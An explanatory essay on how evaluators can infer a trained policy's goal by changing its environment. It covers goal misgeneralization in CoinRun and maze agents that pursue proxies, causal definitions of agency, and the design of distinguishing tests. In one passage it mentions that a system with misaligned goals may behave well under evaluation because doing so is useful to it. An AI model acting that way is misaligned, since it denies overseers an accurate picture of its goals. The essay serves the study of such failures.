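# Inferring the goal of an AI agent that cannot be asked, by changing its environment

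## What it means to infer the goal of a policy that cannot be asked

Inferring the goal of an AI system means working out, from what the system does, which outcome its behavior serves. A chatbot will at least produce an answer when a user asks what it is trying to do, though the answer may be unreliable. A program that plays video games or a controller that moves a robot arm cannot be asked, because it only takes in images or sensor readings and puts out button presses or motor commands. An evaluator who wants to know its goal must therefore study its behavior, and it helps that the evaluator can change the system's surroundings and see what it does next. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field still lacks an established method for reliably attributing goals to systems that act.

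### Policies, environments and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives numerical feedback, and changes so as to receive more of it. The environment is whatever the system acts in, and a state describes that environment at one moment. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the system observes to what it does. If the system observes the whole state, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and the designers use those numbers to train the policy. Training proceeds in episodes, each a single run from a starting state to an end. The training distribution is the range of environments from which the designers draw those episodes, and how often each kind occurs. After training, the designers usually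 freeze the policy, which means its parameters no longer change and it can respond only to what it observes.

Researchers often work with grid worlds, which are among the simplest environments. In Arghal and colleagues' version, the state is the agent's square on an n-by-n grid, the actions are up, down, left and right, and an agent that tries to move into a wall stays where it is. A corridor, which is a grid world with a single row, is enough to set out the whole problem.

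Suppose designers train a mouse-like policy in corridors of various lengths. The mouse starts somewhere in the middle, cheese always lies at the right-hand end, and the mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. After training, the mouse runs to the right every time. The designers' intended goal was for it to get the cheese, but the goal "go right" explains its behavior in every episode equally well.

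The two goals are exactly tied in training. Each can be written as a reward function. One assigns 1 when the mouse stands on the square with the cheese, and the other assigns 1 when it stands on the last square on the right. These are always the same square in training, so the two functions return the same number in every state that training can produce, and any policy earns the same total under both. More episodes of the same kind would not break the tie. If the cheese were at the left-hand end, the mouse would have to run left to earn the reward under the first function, but still right under the second.

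### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

If the mouse now runs right and leaves the cheese behind, it has a proxy goal: an outcome that coincided with the intended goal during training and that the policy pursues instead. Goal misgeneralization is the name for the competent pursuit of such an unintended goal in new environments, after training on a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it in a setting much like the corridor. They trained a network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes in which the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the policy ignored it and navigated to the corner. (Their policy for the game CoinRun likewise ran past a coin that they had moved.)

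The reward in the maze was correct, so the maze is a case of goal misgeneralization rather than goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. In misspecification, the objective that developers supply is itself an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Designers who wanted the mouse to get the cheese but rewarded it for touching the right-hand wall would have misspecified the goal. They could find that mistake by rereading their code, but rereading the code would not have revealed what the maze policy had learned.

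A correct reward can produce the wrong goal because training selects the network's parameters according to how well the resulting policy scores on the training episodes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of the parameters that both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Since the score doesn't distinguish between them, which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, meaning the kinds of rule they tend to favor, and on chance events such as the parameters' random starting values.

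Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favor proxies in many cases, because a proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal and may provide feedback more often. Both are true of running right in the corridor. The network doesn't need to recognize cheese to do it, and every step to the right is progress toward the right-hand end, whereas reaching the cheese is rewarded only once. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but left them caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

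Langosco and colleagues also name two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environments must contain a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but stops correlating with it later. Second, the environments must be diverse enough for the policy to learn robust skills, which is why the corridors above differ in length. In a single fixed corridor, the network could simply memorize "three steps right", and in a new place that sequence would fail rather than serve a different goal. Both conditions are weak, as Langosco and colleagues say, and almost any realistic training problem meets them. They are not sufficient, however. A policy trained under both may still learn to pursue the cheese, so a test is needed to find out whether it has.

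Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the established field closest to this problem, infers a reward function from observed behavior, typically an expert's demonstrations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls IRL's central problem ill-posed because many reward functions yield the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues see a similar ambiguity in training. An observer of the corridor cannot tell from the training episodes which goal the mouse has, and the same episodes gave the training process no information to distinguish the possible goals.

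### Observation and intervention

If the cheese is on the right in all ten thousand training episodes, an evaluator who watches them learns that the mouse goes right in that situation, but not what it would do if the cheese were on the left.

A more varied record would not necessarily reveal the goal. Suppose the training software sometimes put the cheese on the left, and always lit a lamp at whichever end held the cheese. The mouse goes left in those episodes. The record now rules out "go right", but "get the cheese" and "go to the light" fit it equally well, because the software always put the light where the cheese was. To tell these goals apart, the evaluator has to move the cheese without changing the lamp.

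Such a step is an intervention, a change to one part of the environment with the rest held fixed. It is usually written do(C = left), where C is the position of the cheese. This differs from observing that C = left, because in the episodes the evaluator only observes, the lamp has moved too. An intervention overrides whatever process normally sets the cheese's position, which breaks the link between cheese and lamp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, one that comes from outside the system under study, and notes that it need not involve human action. A draft of air that rolled the cheese down the corridor would also count, provided that it changed nothing else that affects where the mouse goes.

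These dependencies can be drawn as a causal graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends directly on the first. The corridor needs three nodes: the position of the cheese (C), the mouse's movement (M), and whether the mouse ends up with the cheese (O). The arrows C → O and M → O are certain, since the outcome depends on both where the cheese is and where the mouse goes. There may also be a third arrow, C → M. It is present if the mouse pursues the cheese, because its movement then depends on where the cheese is, and absent if the mouse just goes right. C never varies during training, so the training record looks the same in both cases. Setting C to the left and watching M shows whether the arrow is present.

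The arrow alone does not identify the goal. A mouse that fled from cheese would have the same arrow, so the evaluator must also look at which way the movement changes. A missing arrow could mean that the network lacks the skill to recognize the cheese in an unfamiliar place.

A policy can respond to a change in its environment only if it can observe the change or learn about it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) analyzes a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, so choosing right yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left yields it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the 0.9 to 0.1, left becomes the better choice, and a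 mouse that pursues cheese should switch to it, provided it is aware of the change. In this set-up, the mouse could become aware by learning over repeated trials. A frozen policy, whose parameters are fixed, does not learn, so it would keep choosing right whatever its goal. The corridor test avoids this problem because the cheese is in plain view, so even a frozen policy can respond to its new position.

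### What would make the attribution correct

Moving the cheese lets the evaluator test a prediction about what the mouse will do. Whether a series of successful predictions means the evaluator has found the mouse's goal depends on what a goal is.

An influential answer comes from *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which describes three stances an opponent can take to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the machine's physical state through the laws of nature. From the design stance, they follow the program and assume that it runs as written. From the intentional stance, they predict the move that would be most rational given the machine's goals, its information and the rules of chess. The best chess programs of the day were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and only the intentional stance worked.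 People predict what animals will do in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can say which way it will go without knowing anything about its training.

On this account, an evaluator is justified in attributing a goal when doing so helps predict behavior. Dennett called the decision to adopt the stance pragmatic, and his definition makes no claim that the machine really has desires. Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) went further, arguing that to be a true believer is to be a system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

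One objection to this test is that it is too easy to pass. Dennett raised it himself with the lectern in his lecture room, to which one might ascribe a desire to stay at the center of the civilized world. He replied that ascribing this desire gives the observer no new predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. Similarly, for the mouse in an open corridor, "its goal is the right-hand end" predicts nothing beyond "it steps right at every moment", so the simpler description is enough. The predictions differ if we widen the corridor and put a barrier across it, so that the way to the right-hand end begins with a step to the left. A mouse with the goal should take the detour, while one that follows the simple rule should bump against the barrier. If the mouse takes the detour, that is initial evidence that ascribing a goal helps predict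 its behavior.

An agent's goals and information jointly determine what it does, which further complicates inferring its goal. Dennett held that ascriptions of beliefs and desires must be interdependent, and that when a prediction fails, people revise what they suppose the agent knew, or how it weighs its goals, before they doubt its rationality. A mouse that runs right, away from the moved cheese, may have the right-hand end as its goal, or it may be pursuing the cheese and using the right-hand end as a proxy cue for where the cheese is. If the evaluator lets the episode run on, the mouse's behavior on arrival can help separate these explanations. Settling at the empty end fits the first, and turning back to search fits the second.

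On the rival view, a goal is an internal state of the network that represents an outcome and drives the policy's actions toward it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) calls the corresponding position about belief representationalism, and says that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of it. Dennett compared the question of whether someone has a belief, on this view, to whether a person is infected with a virus, which is an internal fact that an outside observer can only make educated guesses about.

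For a follower of Dennett, an evaluator has inferred a policy's goal when the candidate goal predicts what the policy does in environments that weren't used to choose that goal, and does so better than rival goals or a plain mechanical rule. If two candidates predicted equally well in every possible environment, there might be no fact about which one the policy had, and Dennett accepted this consequence. On the internal-state view, there would still be a fact about which goal the policy had, and behavior, however much the evaluator collects, is only evidence of the goal. To succeed, the evaluator would have to find the state in the network and show that it produces the behavior.

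Much of the work on trained policies follows Dennett. Shah and colleagues, who cite the intentional stance as their inspiration, call a model's behavior consistent with a goal if one can view that behavior as performing the corresponding task well, without further tuning. By this definition, several goals may be consistent with the same behavior, and the model need not represent any of them internally. Arghal and colleagues think that behavior alone is not enough. A policy may fail to reach an outcome because it lacks the ability, and a system with misaligned internal goals may behave well under evaluation because doing so is useful to it, so they decode a network's internal activations as well as test its behavior. Lack of ability is a problem on either view. The objection about misaligned goals applies less to a small frozen controller than to the language-model agent they study. A follower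 of Dennett could also answer that "behaves well while under evaluation" is a better candidate goal, which a wider range of environments would reveal, but this answer depends on the evaluator being able to build those environments.

The views also differ less as the tests become more varied. Dennett illustrated this with a thermostat. A simple one could just as well control the water level in a tank, so nothing about its workings ties it to heat. The more ways it has of sensing temperature and acting on it, the fewer other jobs the same device could do. Similarly, almost any mechanism could make a mouse go left once in one altered corridor, but far fewer would take it to the cheese around barriers, through unfamiliar mazes and past a lamp at the wrong end.

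## Testing whether a policy adapts when its actions have different effects

Before comparing candidate goals, an evaluator needs some reason to think the policy pursues an outcome at all. A mouse that steps right out of habit behaves the same as one that steps right to reach something, until stepping right stops being useful. Psychologists faced this problem earlier with rats, which cannot report why they press a lever. Their tests also work on trained policies, with some adjustment.

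### Changing the value of the outcome

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it, which psychologists call goal-directed action. It may instead press out of what they call habit, where training has tied the sight of the lever directly to the movement of pressing and the food plays no part when the rat presses.

Outcome devaluation separates the two by making the food unattractive between training and test. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with illness. In the experimental group this was the food earned at the lever, and in the control group it was the other food. When the rats returned to the lever, the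 experimental group pressed less than the control group.

The control group rules out illness simply making rats less active, since both groups had been ill and a later check confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The lever also had to produce nothing during the test. If it had delivered the food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and even a habit would have weakened. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) explains that, without deliveries, the rats had to combine what they had learned about the lever in training with how they valued the food now.

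Long training can reverse the result. In a later experiment that Klossek and colleagues describe, Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the food. The rats with 100 presses cut back, but those with 500 pressed just as much even though they had come to dislike the food.

The way training is arranged also affects whether behavior stays sensitive to the value of its outcome. Rats that could choose between actions that earned different foods stayed sensitive to the value of the food even after extensive training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies to play clips from two cartoons. Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial, and half saw one at a time. The experimenters then showed one cartoon repeatedly until it lost its appeal. Afterward, only the children who had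 been given a choice preferred the butterfly that went with the other cartoon, although both groups had watched about ten clips of each kind during training. An evaluator should likewise expect that a trained policy's good training score does not show whether the outcome plays any part in producing the behavior.

If a devaluation fails to make a reward less desirable, continued work for that reward can look like a habit. Earlier studies fed people a snack until they were full and then tested whether they kept working for it, but someone who plans to eat the snack later has a good reason to continue. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Most of their 107 participants responded in a goal-directed way, whether they had trained for one day or three. Habit-like pressing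 was more common among those on whom the devaluation had worked poorly, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. The effect of long training is therefore much less certain in people than in rats, and anyone who runs such a test has to check that the devaluation worked on the individual being studied.

### Changing what the action causes

*GOALIATH*, which sets out a theory of goal-directed behavior, describes two criteria for such behavior that Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990. The animal must show evidence that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion) and that it knows how its behavior relates to the outcome (the belief criterion). *Hierarchical Action Control* puts these criteria in experimental terms, defining an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in the value of its consequences and to changes in its causal relationship to them. Devaluation tests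 for desire, but testing for belief requires the experimenter to change what the action does.

Pigeons can fail this test. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and that pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then arranged that any peck at the signal canceled the food. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away. With no pecks to cancel it, the food came back, the signal predicted food again, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had been pecking in order to get food, it would have kept from pecking once that brought food, but the food's return made it start pecking again.

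People adapt more readily. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which participants spent three days pressing a key that made a reward more likely. When the experimenters then made pressing reduce the chance of reward, they cut back as much as participants who had trained less.

Heyes and Dickinson argue that such artificial arrangements are needed because evolution fits an animal's reflexes to its natural surroundings. The reflexes look rational there, and only a situation in which actions have unusual consequences can reveal that they are reflexes. The argument applies equally to training, since an agent that always runs right will look purposeful in every corridor that resembles its training corridors.

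They also warn against concluding too much from a failure to adapt, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how much they want sugar solution, and hence how hard they work for it, but only if they have previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that step would wrongly conclude that the rats' behavior was not goal-directed.

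### Disturbing a quantity and watching whether behavior restores it

William Powers, who developed a theory of behavior as the control of perceptions, proposed a test in which the experimenter guesses which quantity the system keeps under control, disturbs it, and compares how far it moves with how far it would have moved if the system had done nothing. The guess remains plausible if the system's behavior cancels most of the disturbance, but it was wrong if the quantity moves about as far as it would have with no response. *Do it yourself* (Runkel, 2003) follows Powers closely and collects games in which two people can try the test on each other.

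In Powers's best-known demonstration, a volunteer and a demonstrator hold opposite ends of two rubber bands that are knotted together above a dot on a whiteboard. The volunteer tries to keep the knot over the dot while the demonstrator moves the other end around. Let q be the knot's distance from the dot, d the distance the demonstrator's pull would move it if the volunteer did nothing, and o the effect of the volunteer's pull, so that q = o + d. If the volunteer responds in proportion to the error, with strength G, then o = −Gq, so q = d / (1 + G). With G = 9, a pull that would have moved the knot 10 centimeters moves it only 1. An onlooker who had guessed that the volunteer was trying to keep a steady hand would drop that guess after seeing the hand move with every pull.

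The test suits a frozen policy because the policy can see the disturbance and has nothing to learn. When the mouse is halfway along the corridor, an evaluator could move the cheese behind it and watch whether the mouse turns round. But even simple systems can pass. A thermostat passes by keeping the heating on longer when someone opens a window. A mouse that only follows the rule "step right" will return to the right-hand end after a push to the left, so it appears to control its distance from that end without knowing the effect of its steps. To find out whether a mouse has that knowledge, the evaluator has to change what a step does.

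### A causal definition of an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition. It is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, is based on how much an objective helps to compress a description of what the system does. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition could count the rock as an agent, because it depends only on the system's actual behavior and not on what the system would have done in other circumstances.

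The formal version starts from a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with an equation that determines each variable from its parents in the graph and from random noise. The object-level variables describe what happens in one episode. For the mouse on the three icy squares, they are its choice of left or right (D), its new position (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). For each of these, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that determines how that variable depends on its parents. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, and Ũ is the rule for where the cheese goes.

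If an experimenter picks the mouse up and puts it on the left square in one episode, the experimenter intervenes on X, and the mouse has no chance to adjust its policy. If the experimenter instead changes the ice in every episode and waits until the mouse's behavior has settled, the experimenter intervenes on X̃. The mouse can now adapt its policy, and an arrow from X̃ to D̃ represents this adaptation.

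The algorithm finds the arrows by testing the variables two at a time. It sets one variable to different values, holds all but the second fixed, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. The mouse moves the way it chose with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q, so choosing right yields the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The table starts from the familiar values, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, then changes each one.

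| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 while q stays at 0.9 makes left the better choice, because the ice now usually carries the mouse the opposite way. A mouse that learns this switches to left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from the ice to the policy. Lowering q while p stays at 0.75 also makes such a mouse switch, so the algorithm draws another arrow from the cheese rule to the policy.

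The mouse's policy thus responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse presumably cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Terminal links capture this difference. A link from W̃ to D̃ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. The policy still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has cut every effect of W on the variables downstream of it.
2. The policy stops responding to W̃ once the experimenter has cut every effect of D on the variables downstream of it.

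The link from the ice fails the first condition. If the experimenter handed out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ended up, the mouse's position would no longer affect the outcome, and the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice. The link from the cheese rule meets the first condition because getting the cheese has no downstream effects in the model to cut. It also meets the second condition. If a conveyor belt carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the position of the cheese.

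The algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal link runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal link runs out of its mechanism. A utility is something the system values for its own sake. All other variables are labeled chance variables. For the mouse, the choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position is a chance variable. Like the arrows in the corridor, the labels do not show whether the mouse seeks cheese or avoids it.

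Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose the target is 20 degrees, the room is at 18, and someone has replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Its rule does not change, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. If the system includes the process that created the thermostat, the rule does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and that process together as an agent.

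### Retraining the policy, informing it, or testing it frozen

By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent and that the policy it produces generally is not, because most trained policies would behave differently only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

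This result is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know a policy's goal, because the training process adapts to the reward, which the evaluator can already read in the code. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze policy that ran to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. If they had retrained it with the cheese in random places, a successful run would have produced a policy that went to the cheese, and under the definition, the training process would have counted as pursuing cheese. That would be true, but it would not explain why the original policy ran to the corner. A test that treats the training process and the policy as one system will therefore miss goal misgeneralization.

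*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers an alternative that does not consider how the system was created. It takes a finished machine and looks for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden environment, and its behavior as a solution to a decision problem in that environment. A frozen policy poses no special difficulty for this approach. However, the approach is so permissive that even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, in which its "actions" affect only an imagined world.

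An evaluator who prefers experiments can apply a changed mechanism in three ways. Suppose the mouse learned on ordinary ice, where p = 0.75, and the evaluator wants to know what it does on ice that usually carries it the wrong way.

Retraining from scratch produces a second policy. If that policy chooses left when the cheese is on the right, the reward and training method together can produce a policy that adapts to the ice. If it doesn't, the training may have been too short or the network unable to learn the task. Neither result applies to the first policy. Continuing to train the first policy's network does test that policy, but its earlier training then affects the result. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, a simulated agent trained in a T-shaped maze for 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps while the left exit gave more reward. The left exit then stopped giving any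 reward, and the agent was slower to switch to the right exit after longer training. A slow change may therefore reflect the amount of earlier training rather than the goal.

Letting the policy observe the change tests the policy itself. The designers could paint the reversed ice blue and train the mouse, with the cheese in view, on both white and blue floors. The evaluator should hold back one combination of floor color and cheese position, because the frozen mouse might have memorized a response to each combination it saw in training. If training covered white floors with the cheese on either side, but blue floors only with the cheese on the right, then the rule "on blue, choose left" fits every blue training episode. On a blue floor with the cheese on the left, a mouse that follows this rule chooses left and usually slides away from the cheese, while a mouse that wants the cheese and has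 learned what blue ice does chooses right.

This is close to the logic of the test on the rats, which also had to combine two things they had learned separately, with no feedback to help them. Success would be good evidence that the policy itself uses the effects of its actions to reach the cheese. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, because the network may simply not have learned to combine floor color with the position of the cheese. A network with memory might not need the paint, since it could work out the ice from its first few slips. (*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that adapting well to a wide enough range of changes requires a causal model of the environment.)

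Testing the policy without retraining it, on reversed ice that looks like ordinary ice, reveals very little, because a policy without memory cannot tell that anything has changed. In a longer corridor, it would step right toward the cheese, slide left, see the cheese still on its right, and step right again until it reached the left-hand wall. The thermostat attached to a cooler fails in the same way. This does not mean that the mouse did not want the cheese. If the policy cannot be retrained, the changes worth making are ones it can see, such as moving the cheese or pushing the mouse to one side.

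Devaluation is even harder to reproduce. The rats learned away from the lever that the food made them ill, but a frozen policy usually has no input that could make cheese worth less to it. The closest equivalent would be to train the policy a little more outside the corridor, where touching cheese now reduces reward, and then test it inside. If the policy then avoided cheese in the corridor, that would be evidence that the cheese mattered to its earlier behavior, unless the extra training had simply taught it to move away from anything that looks like cheese. If it ran to the cheese as before, it might be acting from habit, or it might have failed to connect the two settings.

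### What the verdict depends on

The causal definition gives a yes-or-no answer. The algorithm draws an arrow if the policy differs between any two values of a mechanism under any one setting of the other mechanisms. A mouse that adapts only when the cheese moves from always right to always left therefore gets the same arrow as a mouse that adapts to every change that should affect its choice. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less but did not stop, and a yes-or-no answer discards how much their behavior changed. Graded measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) are meant to keep that information.

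The guarantee that the algorithm recovers the correct labels also depends on strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every combination of changed mechanisms, and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Networks in training often violate both assumptions. Under weaker conditions, Kenton and colleagues say, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The algorithm can also require many comparisons. If each of the mouse's six variables had just two settings, there would be 30 ordered pairs to check and 16 settings of the remaining variables for each, or up to 480 comparisons, and many of them would require the mouse to learn from scratch. Faster methods exist, but they require further assumptions.

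A deeper objection is that someone must choose the variables and sort them into object-level variables and mechanisms before the algorithm can start. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, writing that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". For a repeated game, they can derive the mechanisms from how one round affects the next. This works if the policy changes only between rounds. The division between object-level variables and mechanisms is less clear for an agent that revises its whole approach mid-episode after a single surprise.

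The choice of variables can change the labels. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision, correctness is the utility and the thermometer is a chance variable. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and the utility if it omits correctness. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In actor-critic training, a common method in reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts their reward. A coarse model of this system contains one agent, while a more detailed model contains two, an actor whose utility is the critic's rating and a critic whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

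Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels are relative to the chosen variables, and none of these models is wrong. But the choice of variables can seriously mislead an evaluator trying to tell an intended goal from a proxy. If the model of the icy squares includes the mouse's choice and its position but omits the cheese, the algorithm labels position as the utility, even for a mouse that goes right only because cheese is usually there. Cutting the link between position and cheese would show that position is just a means, but the evaluator can cut it only after thinking to include the cheese in the model.

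## Building environments that separate the intended goal from a proxy

A policy can be clearly goal-directed and still pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. To find out whether it does, an evaluator needs a distinguishing environment, one in which the two goals call for different actions. Researchers at DeepMind demonstrated the general approach in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021). They built a small grid world for each of six questions about what drives an agent, and investigated them by manipulating the environment or the agent's behavior, without touching the network's internal state.

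### From coincidences to tests

A proxy goal can survive training only if pursuing it also earned reward there, so the evaluator starts with the training environments. The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything that regularly coincided with reward during training.
2. Turn each item into a candidate goal.
3. Write down what a competent policy with each goal would do in each altered environment.
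4. Keep the environments in which these predictions differ.
5. Run the frozen policy in them, changing one factor at a time.

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels. The character starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In the levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. At least three things therefore coincided with reward: touching the coin, reaching the wall, and moving as far right as possible.

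| Environment | "Get the coin" | "Reach the end wall" | "Keep moving right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | Runs right to the coin | Runs right to the coin | Runs right to the coin |
| Coin moved to the middle | Goes to the coin | Passes the coin, stops at the wall | Passes the coin, keeps pushing against the wall |
| Coin removed | No clear prediction | Stops at the wall | Keeps pushing against the wall |
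| Coin removed, end wall permeable | No clear prediction | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Goes through the wall and continues |

Moving the coin separates the first goal from the other two, which still predict nearly the same behavior. Making the wall permeable separates those two from each other. Removing the coin provides the right comparison for the last row, which differs only in the wall. It doesn't test the first goal, because a policy that pursues coins would have good reason to run right and look for one where coins have always been.

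The evaluator changes one factor at a time so that a result has one explanation. If the evaluator moved the coin and also redrew the scenery, a policy that ran past the coin might have the wrong goal, or it might have failed to recognize the coin against the new background. Even moving the coin makes two changes, since it disappears from one place and appears in another. To avoid this, the evaluator could leave the original coin at the wall and add a second one halfway. A policy that pursues coins should take the nearer one.

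### CoinRun and the invisible coin

Langosco and colleagues posted the first version of their experiments in 2021 and published them in 2022. Their networks received the pixels of the current image and had no memory. Each trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. Several later teams have rebuilt the same games.

When the researchers placed the coin at random, the CoinRun policy generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles as it had in training. This is strong evidence against the goal "get the coin", but it doesn't show whether the policy was trying to reach the end wall or just to move right. So the researchers made the wall permeable. The policy reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

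In the same experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method. The critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic's estimates therefore fit the goal "reach the wall", while the policy's behavior fits "keep moving right". An evaluator who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would have picked the wrong one.

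Next, the researchers varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted an episode as goal misgeneralization if the policy missed the coin and reached the end of the level. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the policy missed the coin far less often in the test than when none did, and the rate fell further as the share rose.

A count of missed coins needs a baseline, because a policy that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it on the way to the wall. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would hit the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even the policy that had never trained with a coin away from the wall missed fewer coins than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

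A more mundane explanation for such a gap is that a more skillful agent gets further through the levels, so it passes more coins and hits more of them by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with random coin positions, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude program that picked at random among moves to the right, with or without a jump, got the coin 55.50% of the time, though it had never learned to avoid monsters and lava or to keep from getting stuck. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's greater skill plausibly accounts for the whole difference. When they watched their agent play, they found it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

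This may not explain the gap that Langosco and colleagues found, since the two teams used different baselines. If the invisible-coin figure came from an equally skillful policy, skill couldn't explain the gap, which would then be some evidence that the agent weakly pursued the coin. Running one frozen policy with the coin visible and then invisible would settle the question, because only what the policy can see would differ. Shah and colleagues did this in a replication with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory. Their agent earned nearly identical rewards in the two conditions, so that agent, at least, collected coins only by accident.

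Shah and colleagues also tried a different way of separating the coin from the end of the level in training. They placed the coin at random within a stretch at the right-hand end, rather than across the whole level in a few episodes, and widened that stretch for each successive agent. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. According to the notes to their *coinrun videos*, the agent trained with a fixed coin instead runs to the end, dodging obstacles as well as ever, and stays there until the episode times out with zero reward.

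### Mazes, keys and chests

The cheese maze needed more variation to separate the goal from the proxy. After their policy ran to the upper right corner and left the cheese behind, Langosco and colleagues trained further policies with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The policies got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze as the region grew. But they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though reaching the corner no longer always earned the reward. The researchers found this somewhat surprising. An evaluator should therefore list proxies that only sometimes coincide with the reward as well as those that always do.

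In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that no location or direction predicted reward. The color yellow and the line shape still always appeared together. The test maze separated them by containing a yellow gem and a red line. The policy went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

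The agent has misgeneralized if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but not if they wanted it to collect yellow objects. The training reward fits both goals equally well. A forced choice also shows only which object the policy prefers. The policy may ignore shape, or it may go to a red line when nothing yellow is around. Testing it in a maze with only a red line would help distinguish these possibilities.

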